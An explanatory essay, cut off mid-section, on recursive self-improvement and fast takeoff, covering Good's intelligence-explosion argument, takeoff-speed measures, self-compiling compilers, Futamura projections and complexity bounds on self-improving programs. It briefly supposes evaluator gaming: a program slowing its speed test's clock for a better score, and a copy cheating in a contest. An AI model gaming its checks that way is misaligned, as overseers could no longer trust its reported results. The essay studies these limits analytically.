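# Recursive self-improvement in minimal programs and the case for fast takeoff

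## What recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement in which the thing that makes improvements also gets better at making them. According to a well-known forecast based on this idea, once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation will build a more capable successor, and progress will speed up. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for society to respond. Most writers who use the phrase mean a period of days to months.

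The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965, when no machine could design a better machine. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the leading AI companies now talk openly about having one AI system do more and more of the work of designing the next. Programmers and theorists have also built or described very small systems that rewrite, optimise or search for better versions of themselves. Only some of these improve recursively, though the others appear to, so the terms need care.

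### Modification, iteration, recursion

Self-modification is a program changing its own code or parameters, whether or not the program improves. Some computer viruses modify themselves to escape detection, rearranging their code with every copy while keeping the same underlying algorithm. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, puts such programs on the lowest of three levels because their changes don't improve them.

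Iterative improvement is repeated improvement by a procedure that itself stays the same. For example, a program that sorts lists of numbers might adjust its internal tables each night to the patterns in that day's lists, then sort a little faster the next morning. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (Seshadhri et al., 2009) presents a similar program, a sorter that spends a training phase learning what its inputs tend to look like and then settles at a running time that is optimal for those inputs, up to a constant factor.

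It settles because sorting time has a lower limit. To sort a list by comparing numbers, a program has to find out which order the list arrived in, and each comparison yields at most one bit of information. The average number of bits needed is the entropy of the arriving orders, H. For 1,000 numbers in random order, H is about 8,530 bits, so no comparison sorter can average fewer than about 8,530 comparisons. If the lists only ever arrive in one of sixteen equally likely orders, H is 4 bits, and most of the remaining work is reading the list. In general, the lower limit for a list of n numbers is proportional to n + H, a bound that *Extensions of Self-Improving Sorters* (2019) traces to Shannon's information theory. Even getting near this limit requires inputs with suitable structure. Seshadhri and colleagues assume that each position in the list gets its number independently of the others.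 With no such structure, an optimal sorter would need storage on the order of 2^(n log n) bits, which is impractical even for fifty numbers.

So the nightly gains shrink and then stop. The way the program learns from its lists never changes.

A second program searches for faster sorting programs. On its first night it tries ten thousand variants before finding one that runs 1% faster. It then revises how it picks variants, and a gain of the same size takes five thousand tries the next night and two thousand the night after. This process is recursive because the improver (the part of a system that proposes or makes changes) is itself improving. Yampolskiy says such a system "gets better at getting better". The first program fits what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls non-recursive optimisation, in which one component optimises a different one.

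The second program has the same entropy floor as the first. It will probably reach it sooner, and then it will stop improving too. The word "recursive" describes what improves, but not how much or for how long.

Not everyone uses the term this way. Yampolskiy describes a true RSI system as one that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. The reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place, describes each step as yielding exponentially more than the one before. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all the work, through AI doing all of it, to loops whose gains soon stop. The stricter definitions settle in advance whether the gains continue, which is what we want to find out. Ord's is too broad, since it covers nearly all AI development. The middle course is to require that the improver gets better, without requiring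 the gains to be any particular size.

Buying more hardware does not meet even that requirement. A program with twice the memory may run faster, but it is no better at improving itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that engineers a faster kind of memory, which would count.

Recursion also comes in degrees. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, considers the case of Google making its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is technically a recursive loop, but its effect is too small to notice. Bostrom's term *crossover* refers to the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it.

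### Access to one's own code

A program that rewrites itself needs its own source code to work on, and this can look like the deep part of the problem. In fact it is easy. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source. Here is one in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a piece of text under the name c. The second half fills the gap at %r with the same text in quotation marks, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The output matches the line above, character for character. This works because the program uses the text both as a template and as the material that fills it.

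The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is general. Informally, his recursion theorem guarantees that any program can have access to its own code. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, gives the formal version: for any program R that takes two inputs, there is a program S that takes one, such that

S(A) = R(A, ⟨S⟩),

where ⟨S⟩ is the code of S itself. A programmer can therefore write R as though somebody were going to hand over the finished program's code as the second input, and the theorem supplies a program that needs no such help. If R ignores A and prints its second input, S is a quine.

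The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves another form of the theorem that is more directly relevant to improvers. Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program n such that n and f(n) compute the same function. To find it, let b(x) be the program that runs x on x's own code, treats the output as a program, and runs that. Let k be the program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k). Running n runs the program that k outputs when given its own code. That program is f(b(k)), which is f(n).

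It follows that every automatic rewriter leaves at least one program computing exactly what it did before. The rewritten version might still run faster, since the theorem concerns outputs and not speed.

Self-reference does not give a program a way to tell whether a rewrite is any good. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out an algorithm that decides for every program whether it computes a given function. A sorting program that can read all of its own source still has no general method for checking that an arbitrary new version sorts correctly. It can test the new version on examples, which may miss an error, or make only the changes it can prove correct, which may be few.

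### Good's argument

Good's statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes only a few sentences. In steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
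5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is a stronger claim than it looks. If people designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, it should be able to design something better than itself. But this reasoning supports only one round of improvement. An explosion requires the second machine to improve on itself too, and the third, and so on, without the improvements dwindling. Ord observes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. The five steps also don't establish whether the explosion would take a weekend or a century. Most later objections to Good concern one of these gaps.

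Good's other papers partly fill them in. In an IBM research report, Good (1959) guessed that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million. He also argued that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a critical size, so the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would be very short. This argument relies on a threshold, so it would hold even if machines never improved themselves. Good concluded from it that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

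Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the recursive step concretely. People would educate the machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected progress to then be explosive, far faster than in any science before, with medicine among the fields making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

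Good also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement. It could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it had changed "out of all recognition". The argument therefore applies whether a machine edits itself or builds a successor, and Ord counts both as RSI.

### How fast is fast

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by the time between when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence and when a machine is radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Over decades, people could pass laws and negotiate treaties, but within minutes they could rely only on measures already in place.

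People have used these terms more loosely since then. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson has modelled a path on which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, people had been calling this sort of thing a slow takeoff, which Davidson considers a misnomer.

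Part of the reason is a different test, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. It uses world economic output and needs no definition of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything in modern records, so a "slow" takeoff would still transform the world. The test only checks whether a warning period of very rapid growth comes before the extreme growth.

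*A slow takeoff might still look fast* has a simple model of how little warning that could be. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
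| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It doubles again in year 5 alone. This takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output grew much more than threefold a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

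By this standard, almost all past acceleration in economic growth has been slow. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found two candidates. One is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period with sparse records, and appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture.

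The two measures can give different results. A laboratory might go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a week without releasing it, in which case takeoff would be over by Bostrom's measure before it had begun by Christiano's.

### Why look at small programs

When a large AI system improves, the cause is hard to identify. The developers may have bought more chips, hired more people, collected better data or found a better algorithm, and AI tools may have helped with any of these. Only some of that improvement is recursive. The cause is much easier to identify in a program of a few dozen lines, because a reader can inspect every part and trace each gain to its source. If the program relies on something large, such as a language model, the reader can at least see exactly where the boundary between them lies.

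Analyzing such a system mostly means answering four questions. What changes? What can the loop not alter, such as the hardware, a language model or a rule? Who or what judges whether to keep a change? This is the evaluator, which may be a test, a proof or a score. How does the gain change from round to round, where a round is one pass through proposing, judging and adopting a change? The answers for the two sorting programs are as follows.

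| | The program that sorts faster | The program that finds faster sorters |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Its tables of input patterns | The sorters it finds, and its way of searching |
| What stays fixed | The learning procedure, the hardware | The speed test, the hardware |
| What judges | Running time on the company's lists | The speed test, and the number of tries per gain |
| Gain per round | Shrinks to nothing at the entropy floor | May grow while the search improves, then shrinks to nothing at the same floor |

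Both programs complete one round a night. This interval, their generation time, limits their progress separately from the size of each gain. Even a search that has become a thousand times better can't build on its latest results until the next night's round. The speed test stays fixed because, if the second program could rewrite it, the easiest way to get a better score would be to slow down the test's clock.

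## A compiler that optimises itself

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. An optimising compiler also changes the program so that it runs faster but gives the same results. Suppose a program converts a million durations from days to seconds, multiplying each by 60 × 60 × 24. A plain compiler produces machine code that does all three multiplications for every duration, whereas an optimising compiler calculates 86,400 while compiling, so the machine code does only one multiplication per duration.

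A compiler is a program, and programmers often write it in the language it translates. It can then compile its own source code, which is about the simplest way for a program to work on itself.

### The second pass

Suppose an optimising compiler's rules make every program 20% faster, so that a 120-second job takes 100 seconds. Its developers have finished the source code, S, but their only working compiler is an old one that doesn't optimise.

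1. The old compiler translates S into machine code, A. This contains all the new optimising rules but is not itself optimised, and it needs 120 seconds to translate S.
2. A translates S and produces B, the optimised version. B needs only 100 seconds to translate S.
3. B translates S and produces C. C also needs 100 seconds. In fact B and C are the same file, bit for bit.

A and B are translations of the same source code, so they compute the same function, f, from input to output. B is the output of A on S, which is f(S). C is the output of B on S, which is also f(S), so B and C are identical. This holds however good the optimising rules are, provided that the compilers translate correctly and their output depends only on their input. *The magic mix*, a teaching page on compilers, mentions an odd exception in which a programmer hides code in a compiler to raise its version number at every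 recompilation.

The 20% gain is in how fast the compiler runs, not in how fast the programs it produces run. A spreadsheet compiled with A might recalculate in 50 seconds instead of 60. Compiling it with B produces exactly the same spreadsheet, but the compilation finishes a little sooner. Better output does make the compiler faster, because the compiler is one of the programs it can optimise. But the quality of the output depends on the rules in S, which no step changes, so it doesn't improve when the compiler runs faster.

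Programmers rely on the loop stopping here. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, this widely used open-source compiler builds itself three times by default, the first time with whatever compiler the machine already has. The second and third builds should match, and a standard command compares them. If they differed, the programmers would look for a bug.

### Specialising a specialiser

Self-application can go deeper than this and still stop. A specialiser, or partial evaluator, takes a program with two inputs, together with a value for the first input, and produces a program that needs only the second. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised version of a paper from 1971, gives a small example:

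f(x, y) = x × (x × x + x + y + 1) + y × y

Each evaluation takes three multiplications and four additions. If x is always 1, the specialiser can work out in advance that x × x + x + 1 is 3, which leaves

f₁(y) = 1 × (3 + y) + y × y.

This takes two multiplications and two additions. Specialising takes more computation than a single run saves, so it is worthwhile only if the program runs enough times with the same x.

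Programmers usually call the specialiser *mix*. Write p(x, y) for the result of running program p on inputs x and y. Then mix is correct if, for every p, x and y,

mix(p, x)(y) = p(x, y).

On the left, mix produces a program from p and x, and that program runs on y.

We also need an interpreter, which runs a program directly instead of translating it first. Call it int, so that int(source, data) is whatever the source program would produce from the data. Interpreters are easier to write than compilers but usually slower, since they work out the meaning of a line again each time they reach it. Applying mix to an interpreter, and then to itself, gives the three Futamura projections:

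1. **mix(int, source)** is a program that needs only the data. It does what the source program does, but it is in the output language of mix. So mix has compiled the source program.
2. **mix(mix, int)** is a program that takes any source program and produces mix(int, source). It is therefore a compiler.
3. **mix(mix, mix)** is a program that takes any interpreter and produces mix(mix, int). It is a compiler generator, or *cogen*.

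Futamura's paper sets out the first two projections. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), the projections first fully worked on a computer in Copenhagen in 1985. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) describes a practical use of the first projection in Graal, a compiler that translates programs while they run.

It would be natural to hope for something even more powerful from a fourth step. Since mix is itself a program with two inputs, cogen can take it as input. Put mix in place of p, x and y in the correctness equation:

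mix(mix, mix)(mix) = mix(mix, mix), or cogen(mix) = cogen.

The compiler generator, applied to the specialiser that produced it, outputs an exact copy of itself, which makes it a fixed point. *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (Glück, 2009) quotes Futamura's remark that a fifth projection is hardly imaginable because there is "nothing left to specialize with respect to".

Glück points out that even a trivial specialiser leads to a compiler generator that reproduces itself. Such a specialiser might just store the value of x alongside the program and save no work. The loop can therefore reach a fixed point without having found the best program, or even a good one.

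Self-application does bring a speed-up. Running mix on itself produces cogen, and so does running an existing cogen on mix. In Glück's comparison, the second method was about 8.3 times as fast as the first for one specialiser and about 1.6 times as fast for another. But both methods produce the same cogen, so repeating the process brings no further speed-up.

Suppose somebody now writes a better specialiser, and we feed it to a compiler generator made from the old one. The output is a working generator that is partly old and partly new. Feeding the new specialiser to this generator gives another that behaves just like the one we want, although the old specialiser generated its code. A third step gives the final version, and a fourth only reproduces it. Glück shows that the series yields new generators only as long as we supply new specialisers, and that the quality of each generator depends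 only on the last three specialisers.

### Gains that come from measurement

Real compilers can improve a little beyond this fixed point, because they can use information that isn't in the source code. One example is a profile, which records which parts of a program ran during a real job, and how often. The compiler can then favour the parts that run most often. LLVM, the project behind the compiler Clang, says users report that building Clang with a profile cuts its compile times by 20%.

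LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* measures several versions of Clang, each building Clang from source on the same 48-core machine. The last version uses BOLT, a tool that rearranges finished machine code in memory so the processor spends less time waiting for it.

| Version of Clang | Time to build Clang |
|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 253 seconds |
| With a profile and optimisation across files | 203 seconds |
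| The same, rearranged by BOLT | 180 seconds |

The last version is 1.4 times as fast as the first because the developers added something new at each step, first data from real runs and then a different tool with its own data. The speedup didn't come from the compiler getting more out of repeated passes over itself.

The gains also depend on what is being compiled. BOLT cut the time to build Clang by 11%, but the time to build a database program by only 7%, from 136 seconds to 126. When the developers added a profile of the database build, the time fell to just under 125 seconds. *BOLT: A Practical Binary Optimizer for Data Centers and Beyond* reports speed-ups of up to 20.4% for GCC and Clang, even when they have already been optimised with profiles.

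Profiling the rearranged Clang on the same job would probably add very little, since moving code around in memory doesn't change which parts run or how often. The rearranged Clang also compiles other people's programs faster, but the machine code it produces is the same.

### One speed-up or many

Yudkowsky, who expects AI self-improvement to be very fast, used the self-applied compiler in 2008 to argue only that recursion by itself doesn't produce runaway growth. The compiler improves itself, but this doesn't make it any better at finding further improvements.

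He also noticed a way around the fixed point. Suppose the compiler searches through so many possible optimisations that it always runs out of time, and then uses the best it has found. A faster version will get through more of the search before the deadline, so its extra speed will improve the quality of its output.

Yudkowsky estimated the effect by assuming that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, which he called unrealistic. If the original compiler finds a 20% improvement, and sₙ is the speed after n rounds compared with the original, then

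sₙ₊₁ = 1 + 0.2sₙ, starting from s₀ = 1.

The speeds are 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on, approaching 1.25. Each additional gain is a fifth of the one before. Here is how that compares with an ordinary optimising compiler, and with an imaginary one that gains 20% every round:

| Round | Ordinary compiler | Time-limited search | 20% gain every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
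| 3 | 1.20 | 1.248 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 6.19 |

Only the last column shows compounding. All three columns start with the same 20%, so an impressive first round is not evidence of compounding. That evidence has to come from the second round, and preferably several more.

The outcome of Yudkowsky's formula depends on the number 0.2, which we can call k. If k is less than 1, the speed levels off at 1/(1 − k) times the original. If k is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and if k is more than 1, each round adds more than the last.

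Even so, the formula probably overestimates the compiler's gains, because searches tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose instead that each doubling of the search adds 5 percentage points to the gain. The total gain is then 20% after one round, 21.3% after two and 21.4% after three, where it levels off. For the gains to compound, each round would have to find another 20% in code that the previous round had already optimised.

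Yudkowsky's limited point is sound, because the compiler is a counterexample to the claim that any program able to improve itself will take off. But this doesn't settle how strong the feedback would be in a different kind of system. Yudkowsky himself went straight on to discuss EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules.

### Does the limit carry over to AI?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a broader conclusion in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the idea of programs designing better and better versions of themselves without end. One of his analogies was compiler bootstrapping, the use of one version of a compiler to build the next. The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*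 is a reply to the essay.

The analogy has a serious weakness as an argument that AI self-improvement must be bounded. B and C are identical because a compiler has to preserve what a program does. An AI system designing its successor has no such constraint, since the aim would be a successor that can do things the original can't. The proof that the compiler stops improving therefore doesn't apply. Even if there is a limit, we can't tell from the compiler whether it would be just above human ability or far beyond it.

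*Until Its Time Comes*, a mostly sympathetic commentary, reports that Chiang also thought recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. This describes compilers well. They improve when people think of new optimisations and add them to the source code, usually on computers full of software that earlier compilers built. Each new release reaches its own fixed point after compiling itself once or twice, but the larger loop that includes people continues.

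The compiler cannot invent new optimising rules. If it has fifty, it will still have fifty after compiling itself a thousand times. To keep improving, it would need to come up with a fifty-first rule, and the new version would then have to find a rule that the old one could not have found. At present, programmers come up with the new rules. An AI system that could do this as well as they do would not be stuck at the compiler's fixed point.

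The compiler might still get stuck later. Each new rule could be harder to find than the last, or save less time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, cautions that a system's getting better at improving itself over a few generations doesn't necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

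## Two formal models: how far and how fast a program can improve itself

In June 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, whether anyone had a model of agents that, unlike the compiler, find their own improvements. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) excluded genetic algorithms because they make random changes and select survivors using a test that the agents did not pick. Mahoney also excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve. If RSI is possible at all, Mahoney reasoned, very simple agents in a simple simulated world should be able to do it. If nobody could build even those agents, Mahoney saw little reason to believe that people were about to build self-improving AI in the real world.

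In September Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" program that improved itself recursively, along with a draft paper defining recursive self-improvement. The definition implies a limit on how much information such a program can gain. A decade later another computer scientist, Wenyi Wang, built a model of how quickly a program could find the best version of itself.

### A program that improves for ever

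Yampolskiy reproduces Mahoney's definition, which starts with a goal G, a rule that gives every whole number a score. A program P receives a time limit t as input, and P(t) is the number it has printed after t steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished. P has goal G if, beyond some point, extra time never lowers the score of its output and enough extra time always raises it.

A program Q improves on P if both have the goal and Q outscores P at some time limit. (A further condition, which seems to be misprinted in Yampolskiy's survey, is presumably there to stop P from outscoring Q in turn.) Finally, the input −1 serves as a request for the next version. P₁ is recursively self-improving if

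Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i,

and each program in this endless series improves on the one before.

The goal might be to find large prime numbers, for example. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, restates the definition with a simpler one, the identity goal, under which each number is its own score and bigger is better. Two lines of Python are then enough for a program that fits the definition:

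```
i = 1; c = 'i = %d; c = %r\ndef P(t): print(t + i if t >= 0 else c %% (i + 1, c))'
def P(t): print(t + i if t >= 0 else c % (i + 1, c))
```

This is a quine with a counter. P(1000) prints 1001. P(-1) prints the whole program with i = 2, and in that version P(1000) prints 1002. Unless the time limit is too short for the addition, each version prints a larger number than the one before, and the series never ends.

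The program also never gets better at improving itself, because every version uses the same rule to produce the next. Its improvement is therefore iterative, although Mahoney calls it recursive. A person could overtake any version by changing t + i to t * t and allowing enough time. So a proof that a program can improve forever, in Mahoney's sense, is no evidence that it will become good at anything.

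Denis (2008), a list member, objected to the definition on different grounds, arguing in *Re: A model of RSI* that "rewriting itself" is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. In the Python example, the counter could be stored in a separate file, and then the program would never change. Denis's own example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile between pegs one piece at a time. The usual program for solving it keeps a changing list of moves still to be made. According to Denis, anyone who mistook that list for the program would be "watching the wrong program" and would think it was rewriting itself.

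Mahoney agreed that the draft's definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would give a better answer with more time. Mahoney then tried to define the idea by example. Books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers might count as RSI, but machine learning, evolution and economic development would not. Mahoney wanted a process that uses no information beyond what was there at the start, run by agents that know the goal and can test themselves or their offspring against it. Evolution doesn't qualify because its "goal" of competitive fitness isn't the goal of the animals, which want to eat and not die. Mahoney had no formal version of this distinction and asked the list for one.

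The objection matters less for questions about speed and limits. The Python program prints the same numbers wherever we keep the counter, and the bound that follows is also the same.

### Thirty bits from a billion rewrites

The algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount.

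How complex can the nth version of a self-improving program be?

1. The shortest description of P₁ takes K(P₁) bits.
2. Write a small driver program that runs P₁ on the input −1, runs the resulting program on −1, and so on until it reaches Pₙ, which it prints. The driver is the same for every n, so it adds a constant number of bits.
3. The driver has to know when to stop, so it needs the number n. In binary this takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.
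4. The driver, P₁ and n together make up a program that prints Pₙ. The shortest such program can't be any longer, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + small terms.

The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 29.9, so after a billion rewrites the program can be only about 30 bits more complex than it was at the start, apart from the small terms. If it rewrote itself a billion times a second for a billion years, it could gain about 85 bits. The derivation assumes only that each version follows from the last with no outside data and no true randomness, so the limit applies however clever the rewrites are.

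Mahoney's June message had also made the stronger claim that a machine can never output a machine more complex than itself. Another list member, Peter de Blanc, refuted this with an argument quoted in McCabe (2008), *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. A machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in each copy has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so some descendant must be more complex than the first machine. The parent of the earliest such descendant was no more complex than the first machine, so it produced a machine more complex than itself. The Python counter is a machine of this kind. Complexity can grow in a closed system, but only very slowly.

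According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney's result implies that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. In June Mahoney had estimated that a human brain can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge. Under Mahoney's result, a program would need about 2 to the power of 10⁹ rewrites, a number with some 300 million digits, to gain that much complexity by rewriting alone.

This is correct as a statement about information, but it limits what AI can do only if a more capable program has to be more complex.

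### Complexity and capability

The Twitter user @atroyn made that assumption in an argument that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world, and argues that a more intelligent program must be more complex because it captures more of the world's complexity. To improve itself, a program would then have to produce something more complex than itself, which @atroyn considers impossible.

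The second step fails. Suppose one program stores a hundred measurements of a ball's flight over the Moon and draws straight lines between them, while another computes the parabola from the ball's starting position, its speed and the Moon's gravity. The second could easily be shorter, and it predicts better. In general, an ideal reasoner might have quite a short specification, whereas specifying a poor reasoner takes many bits because the description must include its particular errors in each situation.

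Some readers of the exchange suggested a more charitable interpretation, in which the first program is already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, so any more accurate program must be longer. But people don't write programs like that. A first self-improving AI would almost certainly contain a lot of complexity that doesn't improve its predictions, so it could get much better without becoming more complex.

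K also leaves out running time, which is an even bigger omission. It measures the length of a program and puts no limit on how long the program runs. One comment on *Contra Anton* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. The comment compares AlphaZero after a single game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their shortest descriptions are nearly identical, since the source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. But only the second version plays Go well, and the first would take too long to catch up to be useful to someone who wants a strong opponent today.

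McCabe had similarly argued on SL4 that a billion personal computers are vastly more useful than one without being vastly more complex in this sense.

One theorem ties complexity to ability more closely. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. A program might do this for all programs up to a certain size, but that size can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it doesn't follow that a program must take in outside information before it can solve harder problems, because that inference mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Taking in random bits would make a program more complex but no better at mathematics.

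Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, builds a civilisation across galaxies and does science for trillions of years. That civilisation, with everything it knows, has a complexity of 400 bits. It would still be far better at mathematics than its human programmer, whose brain takes many more bits to specify. The theorem limits the civilisation, since it couldn't settle the question for all programs much longer than 400 bits. But that limit is so far beyond human ability that it has no bearing on whether an AI system could greatly surpass people.

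### What a closed system can and can't learn

Part of the complexity argument still holds. If somebody tosses a coin and hides it, a program can't work out how it landed by thinking harder or by building a more intelligent successor. The same is true of any fact about the world that the program can't deduce from what it already knows. A closed program could perhaps work out a great deal of mathematics, but not the layout of a particular city.

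How serious this is depends on how much more a program could do with the information it has or could easily get. For example, a program can know the axioms of a branch of mathematics without having proved every theorem. Real systems also aren't closed. They read, measure and run experiments, and McCabe considered the whole question moot for that reason.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what a program gains by computation alone. It points out that both standard theories of information imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, since the rules of the game and the training procedure are short. This seems plainly wrong for a large network that plays better than any human. The paper argues that the standard theories go wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows everything that follows from the rules.

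Their alternative, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. This produces patterns that travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer with too little computing power to calculate every cell will predict better by learning how these patterns behave, and what it learns isn't stated in the rules. On this measure, computation can create information, so the logarithmic bound no longer applies.

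*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the new measure to language models that generate their own training problems. It concludes that the problems must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model, which would otherwise learn little from them.

Zenil (2026) argues against closed loops in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* and reaches a harsher result than Mahoney's. The paper considers a series of models, each of which learns to imitate a mixture of data, with a share α from outside and the rest from the previous model. Zenil proves that if α shrinks towards zero, the models degenerate. One reason is that rare things disappear. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one of every thousand texts, and its successor trains on a thousand of its texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them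 contains the phrase, in which case a successor that only imitates will never use it, and neither will any later model.

Zenil applies this to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, arguing that they assume systems will need less and less outside input. But Zenil's definition of α includes simulator results and outputs approved by an external checker, as well as human data. AlphaZero needed no human games, but it always had a signal from outside the network because the rules of Go determined who won each game. A system can therefore become independent of people without α approaching zero. The proof is a good reason to expect trouble from models that only imitate themselves, but it doesn't cover a program that writes code and runs it to see whether it works.

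### Would the builder already be as smart?

In his June message, Mahoney also made an argument against self-improvement that doesn't mention complexity. He argued that an agent that could reliably build or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives a version of this as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but it modifies itself and then solves the problem. The original program made the modification, so it counts as part of that program's method of solution. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

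The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, by any route, including building something else". In that sense, the successor can't solve anything the original program can't. But a program that would need a century to solve a problem directly might be able to spend a day building a successor that solves it in an hour. It would then have the answer in about a day instead of a century. Yudkowsky compares the argument to claiming that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since its builders couldn't play Go nearly as well as it does.

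They could also tell that it played well, because anybody who knows the rules can see who won. In a reply of 20 June 2008 in the same thread, Mahoney considered this possibility, using tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. In another version, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should be very good at chess.

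Mahoney saw several difficulties:

- The copy might cheat, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen.
- Chess is finite. Once the agents can play it perfectly, no further improvement is possible.
- Harder and harder factoring problems would avoid that limit, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. People believed it because many had tried and failed. Choosing a set of truly hard problems might take as much intelligence as solving them.
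- Random changes usually make an agent worse, and a contest might be too poor a test to make up for this.

The last difficulty depends on how many games a copy plays against its parent. Suppose one copy in a hundred is better than its parent and beats it in 55% of games, while the other ninety-nine win only 45%, and there are no draws. If a copy takes over after winning a single game, only about 1% of the copies that take over are better than their parents. If it has to win most of a 1,000-game match, more than 90% are. So a parent can reliably pick out a better player than itself, but only by playing a great many games.

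Cheating and running out of tests are more serious, but they are problems with the evaluator and don't show that a builder must be as capable as what it builds.

### A search that changes its own searcher

Mahoney's bound says nothing about speed. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, offers a model in which we can count the steps. There is a finite set of programs, and all that matters about each one is how likely it is to propose each of the others. One program is the target. The process is:

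1. Start with some program.
2. The current program proposes a program at random, according to its own fixed probabilities.
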